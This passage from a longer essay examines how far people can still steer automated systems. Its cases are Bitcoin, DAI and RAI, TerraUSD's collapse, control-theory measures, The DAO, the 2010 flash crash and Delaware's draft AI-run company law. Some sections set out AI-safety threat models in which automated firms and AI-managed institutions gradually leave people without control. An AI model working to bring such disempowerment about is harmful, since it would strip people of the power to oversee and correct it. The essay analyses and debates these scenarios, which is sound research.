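Suppose 30 per cent of the computing power leaves just after an adjustment. The remaining 70 per cent takes about 14.3 minutes (10 ÷ 0.7) to produce each block, so 2,016 blocks take 20 days. The program then multiplies the difficulty by 14/20, or 0.7, and blocks take ten minutes again.

The effect of difficulty on a given amount of computing power is simple arithmetic, so the correction is exact and a fixed rule can work for years. A pegging protocol can't be that precise, because the effect of a rate change in its numerical model depended on how traders felt about it.

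But the adjustment comes after a fixed number of blocks, not days, so a worse disruption takes longer to correct. If 90 per cent of the computing power left, the next 2,016 blocks would take 140 days. The program never changes the difficulty by more than a factor of four at once, so it would then cut it only to a quarter. The following 2,016 blocks would take another 35 days, and a second cut would then correct the timing, almost six months after the miners left.

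China provided a real test in 2021. It had been home to more mining than any other country until the government cracked down in May and June, and miners switched off their machines or shipped them abroad. Bitcoin's own record of blocks shows four cuts in a row:

| Adjustment in 2021 | Change in difficulty | Time for the previous 2,016 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | −16.0% | 16.7 days |
| Mid-June | −5.3% | 14.8 days |
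| Early July | −27.9% | 19.4 days |
| Mid-July | −4.8% | 14.7 days |

The early July cut was the largest in Bitcoin's history up to then and very close to the 30 per cent example. The miners left over several weeks, so the program cut the difficulty four times, by about 45 per cent in total. By early 2022 the difficulty was above its old peak, because miners had set up elsewhere and new ones had joined them.

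Bitcoin adjusted to the ban without anyone having to decide that it should. It both holds a quantity steady and runs without an administrator, but that quantity is only the time between blocks. The same rule does not stabilize the price of a bitcoin, which roughly halved between April and July.

Anyone can write a version of the program with a different difficulty rule, but other people's computers will reject its blocks unless their owners install it too. The users who broke away in 2017 to start Bitcoin Cash changed the rule. They feared few miners would follow them, so they added an emergency provision that cut the difficulty by 20 per cent whenever six blocks took more than 12 hours. Miners learned to stay away until several cuts had made mining very cheap. They then returned, produced blocks far too quickly, and left again when the difficulty rose. That November the developers replaced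 the rule with one that adjusts the difficulty after every block.

The emergency rule failed because miners could read it and plan around it, as borrowers can with a pegging protocol. People had to notice the problem and write a replacement.

### A vote and a formula: DAI and RAI

In both DAI and RAI, the cost of borrowing is supposed to steady the token's price. Holders of a separate token voted on DAI's fee through an organisation called MakerDAO, while a controller changed RAI's rate automatically.

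In early 2019 DAI kept trading a few cents below its one-dollar target. The voters repeatedly raised the annual fee, from 0.5 per cent at the start of the year to 19.5 per cent in May, and the price recovered. This was negative feedback in which people made each adjustment. It took months because the voters had no formula and had to guess how large each rise should be.

The voters had the opposite problem in March 2020, when ether lost more than 40 per cent of its value in a day. The rush to repay loans pushed DAI's price well above a dollar. The voters cut the fee almost to zero, but DAI stayed expensive. The system didn't allow a negative fee at the time, so they couldn't cut it much further.

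The voters then allowed people to borrow DAI against USDC, a token that the company Circle backs with dollars and government debt. In December they approved a facility that swapped USDC for DAI at one to one. No fee formula could have made either change. With the facility in place, if DAI rose to $1.01, anyone could swap one USDC for one DAI and sell it for a cent's profit. After that, DAI usually stayed within a fraction of a cent of a dollar.

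The facility also tied DAI to Circle and its banks. Circle had $3.3 billion in Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed in March 2023. USDC fell below 90 cents, and DAI fell to about 90. Both recovered within days, after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. Although DAI had no single manager, its price that weekend depended on the government's decision.

RAI started in February 2021 with a target price of $3.14. Its controller did well at the narrow task of keeping the price steady. The price stayed close to three dollars that May, when ether fell by more than half in under two weeks. The controller could also set RAI's rate below zero, an option DAI's voters lacked in 2020.

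RAI had a problem because only ether could secure it. Owners of ether can earn roughly 4 per cent a year by *staking* it, or locking it up to help run the Ethereum network. Someone who instead locked up $200 of ether to borrow $100 of RAI gave up about $8 a year in staking income. To make up for this, the target had to fall by about 8 per cent a year, which shrank the borrower's debt but lost money for anyone who held RAI. RAI's rate was negative for long periods. The formula could set the right rate for these conditions, but it couldn't change them by allowing staked ether as security.

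The comparison doesn't show that votes work better than formulas. DAI aimed to be worth a dollar, which people find useful, while RAI aimed only to be steady. DAI also owed most of its later stability to the swap facility rather than to votes on the fee. The two histories do show, as a ladder of questions would lead us to expect, that a formula can take the next action faster than a committee, but somebody higher up has to deal with a problem the formula leaves out.

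People could intervene in both systems. MakerDAO's voters could change the fee, the accepted collateral and the program itself, or shut the system down. RAI's token holders had fewer powers because Reflexer meant to give most of them up, but RAI also had a shutdown procedure.

In 2024 MakerDAO renamed itself Sky and introduced a new token, USDS, which people can exchange one to one for DAI. Sky's token holders still vote on rates. Ballandies and colleagues put MakerDAO's collateral at more than $6.87 billion. RAI never became widely used and was very small by 2024. That year other developers launched HAI, a token with a similar controller that accepts several kinds of collateral, including staked ether.

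### TerraUSD, a loop that amplified the error

TerraUSD relied on traders to keep its price near a dollar, with no vote on a fee and no controller like RAI's. Its program let anyone exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of Luna, a second token whose price could move freely, or the reverse. If TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for a dollar's worth of Luna, and sell the Luna for a two-cent profit. The program destroyed each TerraUSD it took in, so the supply shrank and the price rose.

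The program created new Luna to exchange for TerraUSD. When Luna was worth $80, the program created an eightieth of a Luna for each TerraUSD. At $1 it had to create a whole Luna, and at one cent, a hundred. Traders sold most of the new Luna immediately, which pushed Luna's price down, so the next trader received even more Luna for each TerraUSD.

Suppose, in round numbers, that people hold $18 billion of TerraUSD and all Luna is worth $28 billion. Suppose also that each dollar of TerraUSD people swap lowers Luna's total value by three dollars, because the sales frighten other owners.

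| TerraUSD swapped so far | TerraUSD left | Value of all Luna |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $18 billion | $28 billion |
| $3 billion | $15 billion | $19 billion |
| $5 billion | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| $7 billion | $11 billion | $7 billion |

After $5 billion of swaps, Luna is worth no more than the TerraUSD it is supposed to support. Anyone who works this out wants to swap before the others do, so the swaps speed up. The mechanism corrects small errors and amplifies large ones, though its code doesn't change. If each dollar of swaps took only 50 cents off Luna's value, everyone could get out safely.

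In May 2022 large withdrawals pushed TerraUSD a little below a dollar, and within days the spiral was under way. The program followed its rule correctly throughout, as the supply of Luna went from about 350 million to 6.5 trillion in less than a week and Luna's price fell from around $80 to a tiny fraction of a cent.

Later that month, Buterin proposed in *Two Thought Experiments to Evaluate Automated Stablecoins* (2022) asking whether a token could wind down safely if everyone gradually stopped using it. RAI could, because the ether behind it has value for other reasons, but TerraUSD could not, because Luna was valuable mainly as long as people expected to go on using TerraUSD. This is a good test for a self-regulating system because it covers the case where the regulator has lost its strength.

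People were more involved in TerraUSD's program than its supporters claimed. During the collapse, a foundation that supported the token spent most of a reserve of about 80,000 bitcoins trying to prop up the price. The network's operators also halted the whole system twice, but neither measure stopped the collapse.

TerraUSD slipped below a dollar in May 2021, and its co-founder, Do Kwon, credited the recovery to the program designed to hold its price there. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that a trading firm had secretly bought large amounts of the token to bring the price back. Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025 and admitted that he had hidden the firm's part in the recovery.

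## Whether losing human steering is a change in kind or in degree

Whether people can still steer a system depends on which power over it we mean. The operators of TerraUSD's network could stop it, and did so twice in May 2022, but they couldn't make people want the token again. No user can stop the Bitcoin network, but any user can sell their coins and leave.

### Five powers

An office worker who finds the room too hot may be able to switch off the heating, have the thermostat replaced, turn down the dial, persuade the firm to stop paying for gas, or work from home. In general, people may have the power to stop a system, replace its parts, change its target, cut off its resources, or leave it. If the landlord locks the dial in a box, the worker loses the power to change the target but keeps the others.

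| Case | Who can stop it? | Who can replace its parts? | Who can change its target? | Who can starve it? | Who can leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegging protocol with voters | Voters, if it has a shutdown procedure | Voters | Voters | Borrowers and holders, if enough of them go | Any borrower or holder, at a price |
| The same protocol after the voters give up their powers | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Borrowers and holders, if enough of them go | Any borrower or holder, at a price |
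| Bitcoin | Nobody alone | Each user, on her own computer | Only those who agree, for themselves | Miners and holders, if enough of them go | Anyone |
| San Francisco shop | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs or the customers | Staff and customers |

The ladder of questions about who sets a system's rules doesn't cover all of these powers. A borrower who sets no rules can still repay her loan and leave. Having one power also doesn't guarantee having another. For example, the power to terminate a company under the draft Delaware law isn't a power to change its aims.

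One person can leave a market system, but depriving it of the participation it needs usually takes many people. A roaster who switches from coffee to tea has left the coffee market, but the market carries on without her. Leaving can also be hardest when most people want to, as DAI's borrowers found when they rushed to repay their loans in March 2020.

People can lose these powers years apart, which can make it hard to name the day they lost control. Suppose the owner of a chain of cafés lets software set her prices. When the manager who used to set them retires, nobody on the staff can take over from the software at short notice. Later the software's maker removes the option to choose a target other than profit. The owner can still switch the software off, but once her suppliers and delivery firms deal only with software, doing so means closing the cafés. She can sell the chain at any point.

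### What the yes-or-no test leaves out

Control engineers have a precise version of the question. *Controllability* is whether the available inputs can bring a system to any chosen state. In 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave a test for it. For a linear system with $n$ variables,

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t),$$

the matrix $B$ describes what an input $u$ changes at once, $AB$ what it changes one step later, and so on. The system is controllable if the columns of $[B \;\; AB \;\; \dots \;\; A^{n-1}B]$ point in $n$ independent directions, or in other words if this matrix has rank $n$.

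A system with two variables is enough to see how the test works. Let $x_1$ be how far a market has moved from where it started, and $x_2$ a setting that people can adjust by choosing $u$. At each step,

$$x_1' = 0.9\,x_1 + s\,x_2, \qquad x_2' = 0.8\,x_2 + u.$$

Both quantities fade if nobody does anything. The number $s$ is how strongly the people's lever still reaches the market. Here Kalman's matrix is

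$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & s \\ 1 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix},$$

which has rank 2 unless $s$ is exactly zero. At zero the rank is 1, because people can still adjust the setting, but the setting no longer affects the market.

Suppose both variables start at zero and people want to move the market by 1 in two steps. Their first input changes only the setting. At the next step, the market moves by $s$ times that input, so the input has to be $1/s$, which is 10 when $s$ is 0.1 and 100 when $s$ is 0.01. When $s$ is zero, no input can move the market by 1 in two steps.

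In practice, people can't make the input as large as they like, because voters will accept only so large a fee and a central bank has only so much money. If no input can exceed 20, people can no longer make the move in two steps once $s$ drops below 0.05, even though the rank is still 2 and the system therefore passes Kalman's test. They may be able to make the same move more slowly by holding the input at 20 for longer.

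| Strength of the lever, $s$ | First input needed to move the market in two steps | Steps needed if no input exceeds 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | Never quite gets there |
| 0 | No input is enough | Never |

At 0.001, the effect of past inputs fades as fast as people can add to it. People therefore lose the ability to move the system quickly at 0.05 and slowly at 0.001, but the rank changes only at zero. Someone who watched only the rank would still conclude that people could steer the system long after their inputs had stopped being useful.

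Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, call the rank test qualitative for this reason. They measure difficulty by control energy, the sum of the squared inputs. If people also want the setting back at zero after the two steps, they need inputs of 10 and −8 when $s$ is 0.1, a total energy of 164. When $s$ is 0.01 they need 16,400, so a lever ten times weaker takes a hundred times as much energy to use.

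In one of their examples, each member of a chain sends half of what it receives to the next, and people control only the first. The chain passes Kalman's test at any length. But people must push the first member by 512 to move the tenth by 1, and by more than half a million to move the twentieth by 1. A minister would have much the same trouble if orders went through ten departments and each carried out half of what it was told.

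Pasqualetti and colleagues also prove that in a large class of stable networks, the energy needed for control grows exponentially with the size of the network if the number of control points stays the same. In some networks, the energy need not grow if people control a fixed share of the members. An organisation is not a linear network, but the result suggests that people working throughout an organisation may keep more influence over it than a few people with impressive powers at the top.

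*The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) reports that most networks chosen to do best on a yes-or-no test of their structure are uncontrollable in practice. It proposes a cut-off for when control is too weak, based on the size of measurement errors and how precisely people need to hit the target. The cut-off in the small model also depends on what people need. If moving the market by 0.1 were enough, they could still do it in two steps until $s$ fell to 0.005.

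The yes-or-no answer and the graded one are mathematically compatible. As *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2014) explains, the average energy needed to steer a system becomes infinite when the system is uncontrollable. People can therefore lose control gradually and still reach a point where no amount of money or time helps.

### When switching it off doesn't bring back the past

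In the linear model, if $s$ falls to 0.001 for ten years and then returns to 0.1, people can steer exactly as well as before. In practice, they may have forgotten how, so the model can understate the lasting effect of a period with little human steering.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models this with a level of human skill that can settle either high or low. A simple version has the same feature. Let $z$ be the share of a coffee trader's staff who can set prices without software, and suppose that when the software is off, $z$ changes each year by

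$$0.5\,z(1-z)(z-0.3).$$

Skilled staff train the others, but when fewer than 30 per cent of the staff have the skill, there are too few to replace those who leave. If the firm switches off its software when the share is 40 per cent, the share rises by 1.2 percentage points in the first year and keeps rising. If the firm waits until the share is 20 per cent, the share falls by another 0.8 points in the first year and keeps falling, even though the firm has gone back to its old way of working. To recover, the firm has to do something it never had to do before, such as hire enough skilled people to get above 30 per cent. The paper recommends apprenticeships and protected practice for the same reason.

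Nobody has yet shown that human skills have such a threshold. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which has a similar model, states that the evidence supports its figures for how fast skills decay, but that the threshold remains a hypothesis. The model also implies that people lose the most skill when a system is perfectly reliable, because they never have to step in. The paper therefore recommends regular drills, and cites American aviation regulators' advice that pilots do more manual flying.

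A system can change its surroundings as well as its users. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026) describes a traffic controller that adjusts to traffic patterns it has itself produced. Once it has run long enough, turning it off doesn't bring back the old traffic, and people have to reset the signals and recalibrate the sensors. Similarly, if lenders have spent years making loans on the assumption that a token is worth a dollar, shutting down its pegging program won't undo those loans.

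Claims that automation can't be undone usually assume that some conditions stay fixed. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that once software does a job more cheaply than an employee, after allowing for risk, a firm that minimises its costs will never go back to the employee. The proof assumes that the employee's costs and the firm's constraints stay the same and that switching costs are negligible. A new law or a retrained employee could bring people back, so the result covers only what firms will do if nobody intervenes and leaves open whether anybody could.

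### The case for a change in kind

Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, has argued that people can control every part of a process without controlling the process as a whole. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) begins with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a window, the others keep going and he catches up. Different people lead at different times. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group.

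Critch then imagines companies that adopt management software because their competitors have. The automated companies trade faster with each other than with anyone else, and they come to produce nearly everything without human workers, under objectives that nobody fully understands. Software replaces the managers first in one version and the engineers first in another. In a third, the banks automate to avoid falling behind. In every version, the companies eventually use up resources that people need to live.

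Competitive pressure is the control loop in all three versions, since a company that holds back loses business to one that doesn't. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained that a market's roles and structure account for such an outcome better than particular firms' choices do. A government could shut down any one company and change little, because another would take its place. Critch therefore recommends reducing the pressure as well as making each system safer. He declines to call the process an agent because he thinks the label would cause more confusion than it was worth. This agrees with the result of the causal test for markets.

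But the coffee market already carries on whichever traders take part, and nobody concludes that people have lost control of it. Critics also asked what goes wrong if each automated company does what its owners want, since owners don't want to run out of drinking water. Critch's best answer is that each company may gain from using the water, even though all of them suffer when it is gone. That is a serious problem, but fishermen who share a fishery already face it. Critch has shown that people can control every part of a market without controlling the whole, but he hasn't yet explained what would be new about a market without people in it.

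*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people keep institutions in line in two ways: they vote, strike and choose what to buy, and institutions depend on them for labour, taxes and soldiers. A woman can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of people grew, shipped and roasted it, and she has the money because somebody needs her work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and workers receive about 60 per cent of income. If a government treats its people badly enough, it loses their taxes, or its police refuse to fire on a crowd.

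If software did nearly all the work, this dependence would disappear, even if every law and election stayed in place. In the two-variable model, people would still choose $u$ while $s$ fell. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the end of such a shift as a society in which people keep their votes and formal authority, but processes that no longer depend on them make the actual decisions.

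Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of economic power and less say in what the economy is for. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can't reliably get food, land or energy, because automated firms outbid them. Using one institution to fix another may also backfire. If a state taxed automated companies and paid everybody an income, citizens would have money again, but they would rely for it on a state that no longer needed them.

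The closest historical evidence Kulveit and colleagues have is the *rentier state*, which lives on oil or similar revenue and needs little tax from its citizens. Such states have often been less answerable to their people. But Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so dependence on taxpayers can't be the only thing that keeps a government answerable. Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, though, and as Kulveit and colleagues observe, we have never seen what happens when institutions don't rely on people at all. The lack of precedent makes the danger easy to overlook, and means nobody can test their claim directly.

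### The case for a change in degree

The political theorist David Runciman argued in *The Handover* (2023) that people have lived for centuries with powerful artificial agents, namely states and corporations. People built them to do what no individual could, and they outlive their makers. A state can hold its citizens to debts that their grandparents took on. No citizen can stop it, and leaving it usually means entering another. If this counts as human steering, it is already very diluted.

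Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, makes a similar case about companies. She dates the separation of the business corporation from human beings to the seventeenth century. In 1657 the English East India Company's charter required it to hold a permanent fund of capital, whereas earlier companies had often raised money afresh. Boards came to act for this capital rather than for the particular people who had invested it. She quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's point that Peugeot could dismiss all its managers and sell all its shares and still be Peugeot. She suggests that directors are already so tightly constrained that replacing them with AI may make less difference than it appears to.

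Watson shows persuasively that corporations don't need any particular person. A company can do without any one of its managers because it can hire another, but it doesn't follow that it can do without managers altogether. Kulveit and colleagues are asking what happens when corporations no longer need people at all.

By the 1850s the East India Company ruled much of India, and no individual could have steered it. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled. British forces put down the rebellion, but in 1858 Parliament took over the government of India. The company had been a separate legal person for more than 250 years, yet it still relied on soldiers who could rebel and on a legislature that could take away its powers. Replacing the soldiers with machines would have removed the first of these checks.

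Another reply is that most people might lose power, but not everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, points out that people would still own the companies when wages had disappeared, so the income would go to the owners and governments could tax it. The few dozen people who lead the main states and AI companies would also have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and reliable AI advisers to warn them. The notes offer an explicit guess that total loss of human control, in a world where AI systems do what their operators intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't do what their operators intend.

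If that is right, steering would pass from many people to a few. Everyone else would have no more say than if nobody were in charge. The practical difference is that they could appeal to the few, bargain with them or overthrow them.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, doubts that ownership would be enough to keep control. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he pointed out that kings once owned everything and had absolute power, yet ended up as figureheads with little freedom to act. The comparison is a good warning to shareholders that owners can lose control. But kings lost power to ministers and parliaments, who wanted it, so the comparison leaves open whether control can pass to nobody.

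Much depends on whether keeping people in charge costs a company money once or every year. Suppose two companies of equal size both grow by 20 per cent a year, and one pays 5 per cent of its value, once, for software that its owners can reliably overrule. It will always be 95 per cent as large as its rival. If keeping people in charge instead slows its growth to 18 per cent a year, it will be about 71 per cent as large after 20 years and 19 per cent as large after a century. Those who expect some people to stay in control tend to assume a single payment, while those who expect everyone to lose control tend to assume a recurring cost. There is little evidence either way, though many safety rules do have recurring costs, which governments deal with by imposing the rules on every competitor.

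In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to notice what is happening, argue about it and organise, perhaps before the most capable systems exist. He thinks this could slow the process, reverse it or turn it into open conflict. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

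He is right that a forecast that leaves out opposition is incomplete, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that people can respond better to a slow problem once they see how it develops. But opposition needs leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. A society that waited until the harm was obvious might still want to resist but have little power to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* also criticises the habit of leaving the problem to future AI systems, which assumes that people will still be able to get those systems to work on it.

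### Losing the power to get power back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a way to combine the two views. It puts human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. The condition about restoring influence is more useful than the scale, because a single number doesn't show which of the five powers people have lost, and the paper doesn't settle how to measure influence.

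A café owner who can't set her own prices but can hire someone who knows how has lost a power for a while. If nobody has that skill any more, but she can still close her cafés and start again, she is worse off but can regain control. These losses differ only in how hard they are to reverse. The loss becomes a change in kind when none of her remaining powers would let her recover the others, however much she wanted to steer again.

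"Realistic" is also a matter of degree, so nobody will be able to identify the exact moment when people can no longer regain control. Similarly, there is no exact point at which a swimmer carried out by a current can no longer get back, but being ten metres from the beach is very different from being ten miles away. The degree view describes the gradual loss of steering well, but the kind view is right that this loss can eventually become irreversible and that people may notice nothing unusual while it is happening.

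### The DAO and its successors

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a network that keeps a shared record like Bitcoin's and also runs programs. In the spring of 2016, thousands of people paid in ether worth about $150 million. Under the fund's terms, its code took precedence over any other description of it. On 17 June somebody found that the program would pay out the same money repeatedly before it updated their balance, and used this to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million, into a separate account.

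The investors couldn't stop the program or repair it in time. But its rules also kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, during which Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the network's software. Most miners and users adopted it on 20 July, and it moved the ether, without the attacker's consent, to a program from which investors could take their money back. A minority refused and kept the old record going as Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the ether.

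People had lost the power to steer the fund, but not the larger system that included Ethereum. In control theory terms, the developers added an input. They could do so because Ethereum was a year old and ran on computers whose owners were willing to install new software. Kulveit and colleagues describe this sort of dependence on people. Those who disagreed with the change used their power to leave.

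The same means of control soon became much weaker. In November 2017 a user destroyed a piece of code that several hundred Ethereum wallets shared, apparently by accident, and froze about 514,000 ether worth more than $150 million. Developers could have released it with another change to the software, but by then many more people relied on the record staying as it was, and few wanted another split. In an April 2018 vote weighted by ether, a majority of the votes cast opposed a rescue, and the wallets remain frozen. People still had the power to change Ethereum, but it had become too hard to use, as in the model when $s$ falls and the rank stays at 2.

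In the best-documented recent case, people did intervene. On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on a newer network called Sui. Roughly 100 organisations, called validators, process Sui's transactions, and within hours enough of them were ignoring the attacker's accounts to freeze about $162 million. A week later, validators and token holders with about 90 per cent of the voting power approved a software change that moved the frozen money without the attacker's signature. The attacker had already moved the remaining $60 million or so to Ethereum, where Sui's validators could not freeze or recover it.

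Sui was seven years newer than The DAO and much faster, so human steering doesn't simply decline as technology advances. A network with 100 known operators is easier to change than one with many thousands of unknown operators. This may be good or bad, because operators who can seize a thief's money could also take money from anyone else. In all three cases, people ran the computers and could choose what to install, so we can't learn from them what would happen if programs made that choice as well.

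### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when, at 2:32 p.m., an investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to the S&P 500 index of large companies. According to the regulators' joint report, the firm used a program set to match 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to each other, which raised trading volume and made the firm's program sell faster. This positive feedback did not depend on any particular trader.

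Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, largely among themselves, and the price fell 1.7 per cent. At 2:45:28 a mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange detected that further sales could push the price down too far and paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

The pause was still a form of human steering, because people at the exchange had decided years earlier that trading should stop in such conditions. No person decided to pause the market at the time, and nobody could have understood what was happening in those 15 seconds. The exchange had kept its ability to stop trading by letting an automatic system determine when to do so, much as a householder who fits a smoke alarm doesn't have to be awake when it goes off.

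An automatic stop covers only what its designers foresaw. The pause applied to the futures contract, and many individual shares kept falling for several minutes. Some sold for a penny and others for $100,000. People stepped in that evening, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from their pre-crash levels. Within weeks, regulators approved automatic pauses for individual shares too.

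Those pauses caused problems themselves on 24 August 2015, when they halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders couldn't tell what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held weren't trading, so some of the pauses made prices less reliable. The exchanges and regulators then spent more than a year rewriting the rules for restarting trading.

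## Companies managed by software: the Delaware draft and the first trials

Andon Labs can close its San Francisco shop whenever it likes. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law already allowed a business with no owner who could close it. His *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners, called members, normally risk only what they invest. A programmer forms an LLC with herself as the only member. She writes into its operating agreement, the company's internal governing contract, that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, and then she resigns. No court would recognise the program as a person, but it now directs an LLC, which the law already allows to own property and make contracts.

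In *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law*, Gervais and Nay (2023) add that a company can lose its last member by accident, for example when all the partners die. They also point out that one permissive state might be enough for such companies to operate throughout the country.

The weak point is the programmer's resignation, because many states dissolve an LLC that has no members for a few months, and lawyers disagree about whether an operating agreement can prevent this. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), thought there were other ways to put a program in control of a company. He worried most about criminals using such companies, because a court can't jail a program. He also doubted that states would change their laws to prevent this, since they compete for companies' registration fees.

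Even if the law allows such companies, they have to survive in business. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that owners let managers use their judgement because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. A manager with orders to buy coffee at $3 a pound would miss a fall to $2.50, and one with orders to buy at the lowest price might choose a supplier whose workers are about to strike. Software that follows fixed instructions can therefore run only simple businesses. Fagan's example is a newsletter that collects articles from the web, emails them to subscribers and takes their payments. If everyone lost track of who owned it, it could go on publishing, and nobody would know whom to tax. Fagan would let the first person to take control of such a program own it, and would add a bounty if ownership alone wasn't worth the trouble.

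His reason for keeping human managers applies less well to a language model, which can read about the strike and take it into account. Experiments are needed to show whether it does so reliably enough to run a business, and Delaware may soon allow some.

### What the Delaware draft would create

More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home in Delaware (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated 2 June 2026, would create a new kind of business called an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. It would exist only inside a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which the state may exempt participants from some of its rules.

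An AIC has exactly one member, which can be a person or another Delaware business. The member chooses an AI agent as the company's manager. The draft would rule out Bayern's ownerless company, because an AIC that loses its member must dissolve, whatever its operating agreement provides. One AIC can't own another, and a member that is a company must name a human as its representative.

The draft defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts to achieve "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The software decides how to pursue its goals but does not set them. This definition is broad enough that a thermostat run by software arguably meets it, as does a pegging program with a fixed rule. Unlike the causal test, it does not require the software to change its behaviour when its actions have different effects. The draft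 also uses "agent" in the ordinary legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf when it calls the manager "an agent of the AIC".

The member has to put in enough cash at the start and add more whenever the company runs short. The company's assets must exceed its debts by a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. In return, the member generally doesn't have to pay for harm the company does, if the company had enough capital at the time. The member loses this protection if they used the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or let it do business that they should have known was outside its stated purpose.

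The draft leaves the value of this protection unclear. Suppose the minimum capital is $100,000, and an AIC has assets of $400,000 and debts of $150,000, so it meets the minimum. A supplier then wins $2 million in damages from it. The company now owes $2.15 million and needs assets of more than $2.25 million to meet the minimum again. Read alone, the duty to keep the company funded would make the member pay in another $1.85 million, and creditors could enforce that duty. But another section makes only the company liable for its debts. If the funding duty prevails, the member has little protection against a large claim. If the liability section prevails, the supplier may recover only a fraction of its loss.

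### Knowledge and intent by presumption

Many legal claims depend on what a company knew or intended, and courts usually decide this by looking at the people who work for it. An AIC may have no such people. Section 81-103 of the draft therefore presumes that the AI agent and the company know any fact that the agent has stored or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

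Suppose an AIC supplies candles to hotels, and its manager orders a cheap wax that gives off harmful fumes. One manager might have weighed the danger and gone ahead. Another might have had the safety data in its training but never connected it with the order. A third might have picked the supplier with a random number. If the danger was foreseeable, the law would presume that all three intended the harm.

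The main views of agency are meant to capture these differences, so a court's finding that an AIC intended something would be no evidence either way about whether its manager is an agent in the philosophical sense. The presumption is still sensible, because the hotel's guests could hardly prove what happened inside a language model, and they shouldn't lose their case for lack of proof that nobody can provide.

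Section 81-103 and Dennett's intentional stance both credit a system with the beliefs it ought to have. For Dennett, though, attributing a belief is justified only if it helps predict what the system will do. If the wax buyer ignored safety data in every order, someone trying to predict its next order would stop assuming it knew of the danger, while a court would still presume that it did.

The words "can derive" may also be too broad. A chemist could work out the hazards of thousands of compounds, but we don't say she knows all those hazards. The draft doesn't explain what evidence would rebut the presumptions, and Fasken considers it uncertain how they would work in practice.

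### Who could still steer such a company?

Delaware's draft leaves people with most of the five powers over a system.

| Power | The member | The state and others |
|---|---|---|
| Stop it | Can dissolve the company, and must swear at the outset that it can shut down the agent | The Secretary of State can order it to dissolve; creditors and the Attorney General can ask a court to do so |
| Replace its parts | Can alter the agent's structure, abilities and training | No direct power |
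| Change its target | Can rewrite the company's statement of purpose | The state can limit the purpose when it approves the trial |
| Starve it | Cannot while the company runs, because the member must keep it funded | Business partners can stop dealing with it |
| Leave it | Can transfer the whole interest to another eligible owner | Business partners can go elsewhere, once their contracts allow it |

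No clause expressly lets the member dismiss a manager that is still running. This looks more like an oversight than a real limit, since a member who can retrain the agent or shut it down hardly needs a separate power to dismiss it. If the company has no manager, the member must appoint a new one within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

The member also controls the company's lawsuits. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe a company that can sue "at the agent's direction". But under section 81-702 of the draft, only the member may bring a case in the company's name to enforce its rights.

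Some limits would apply automatically. A trial could last no more than 24 months, and the law would expire after 36 months unless the legislature extended it. Like the five-second pause at the Chicago exchange, these limits are a way for people to steer in advance.

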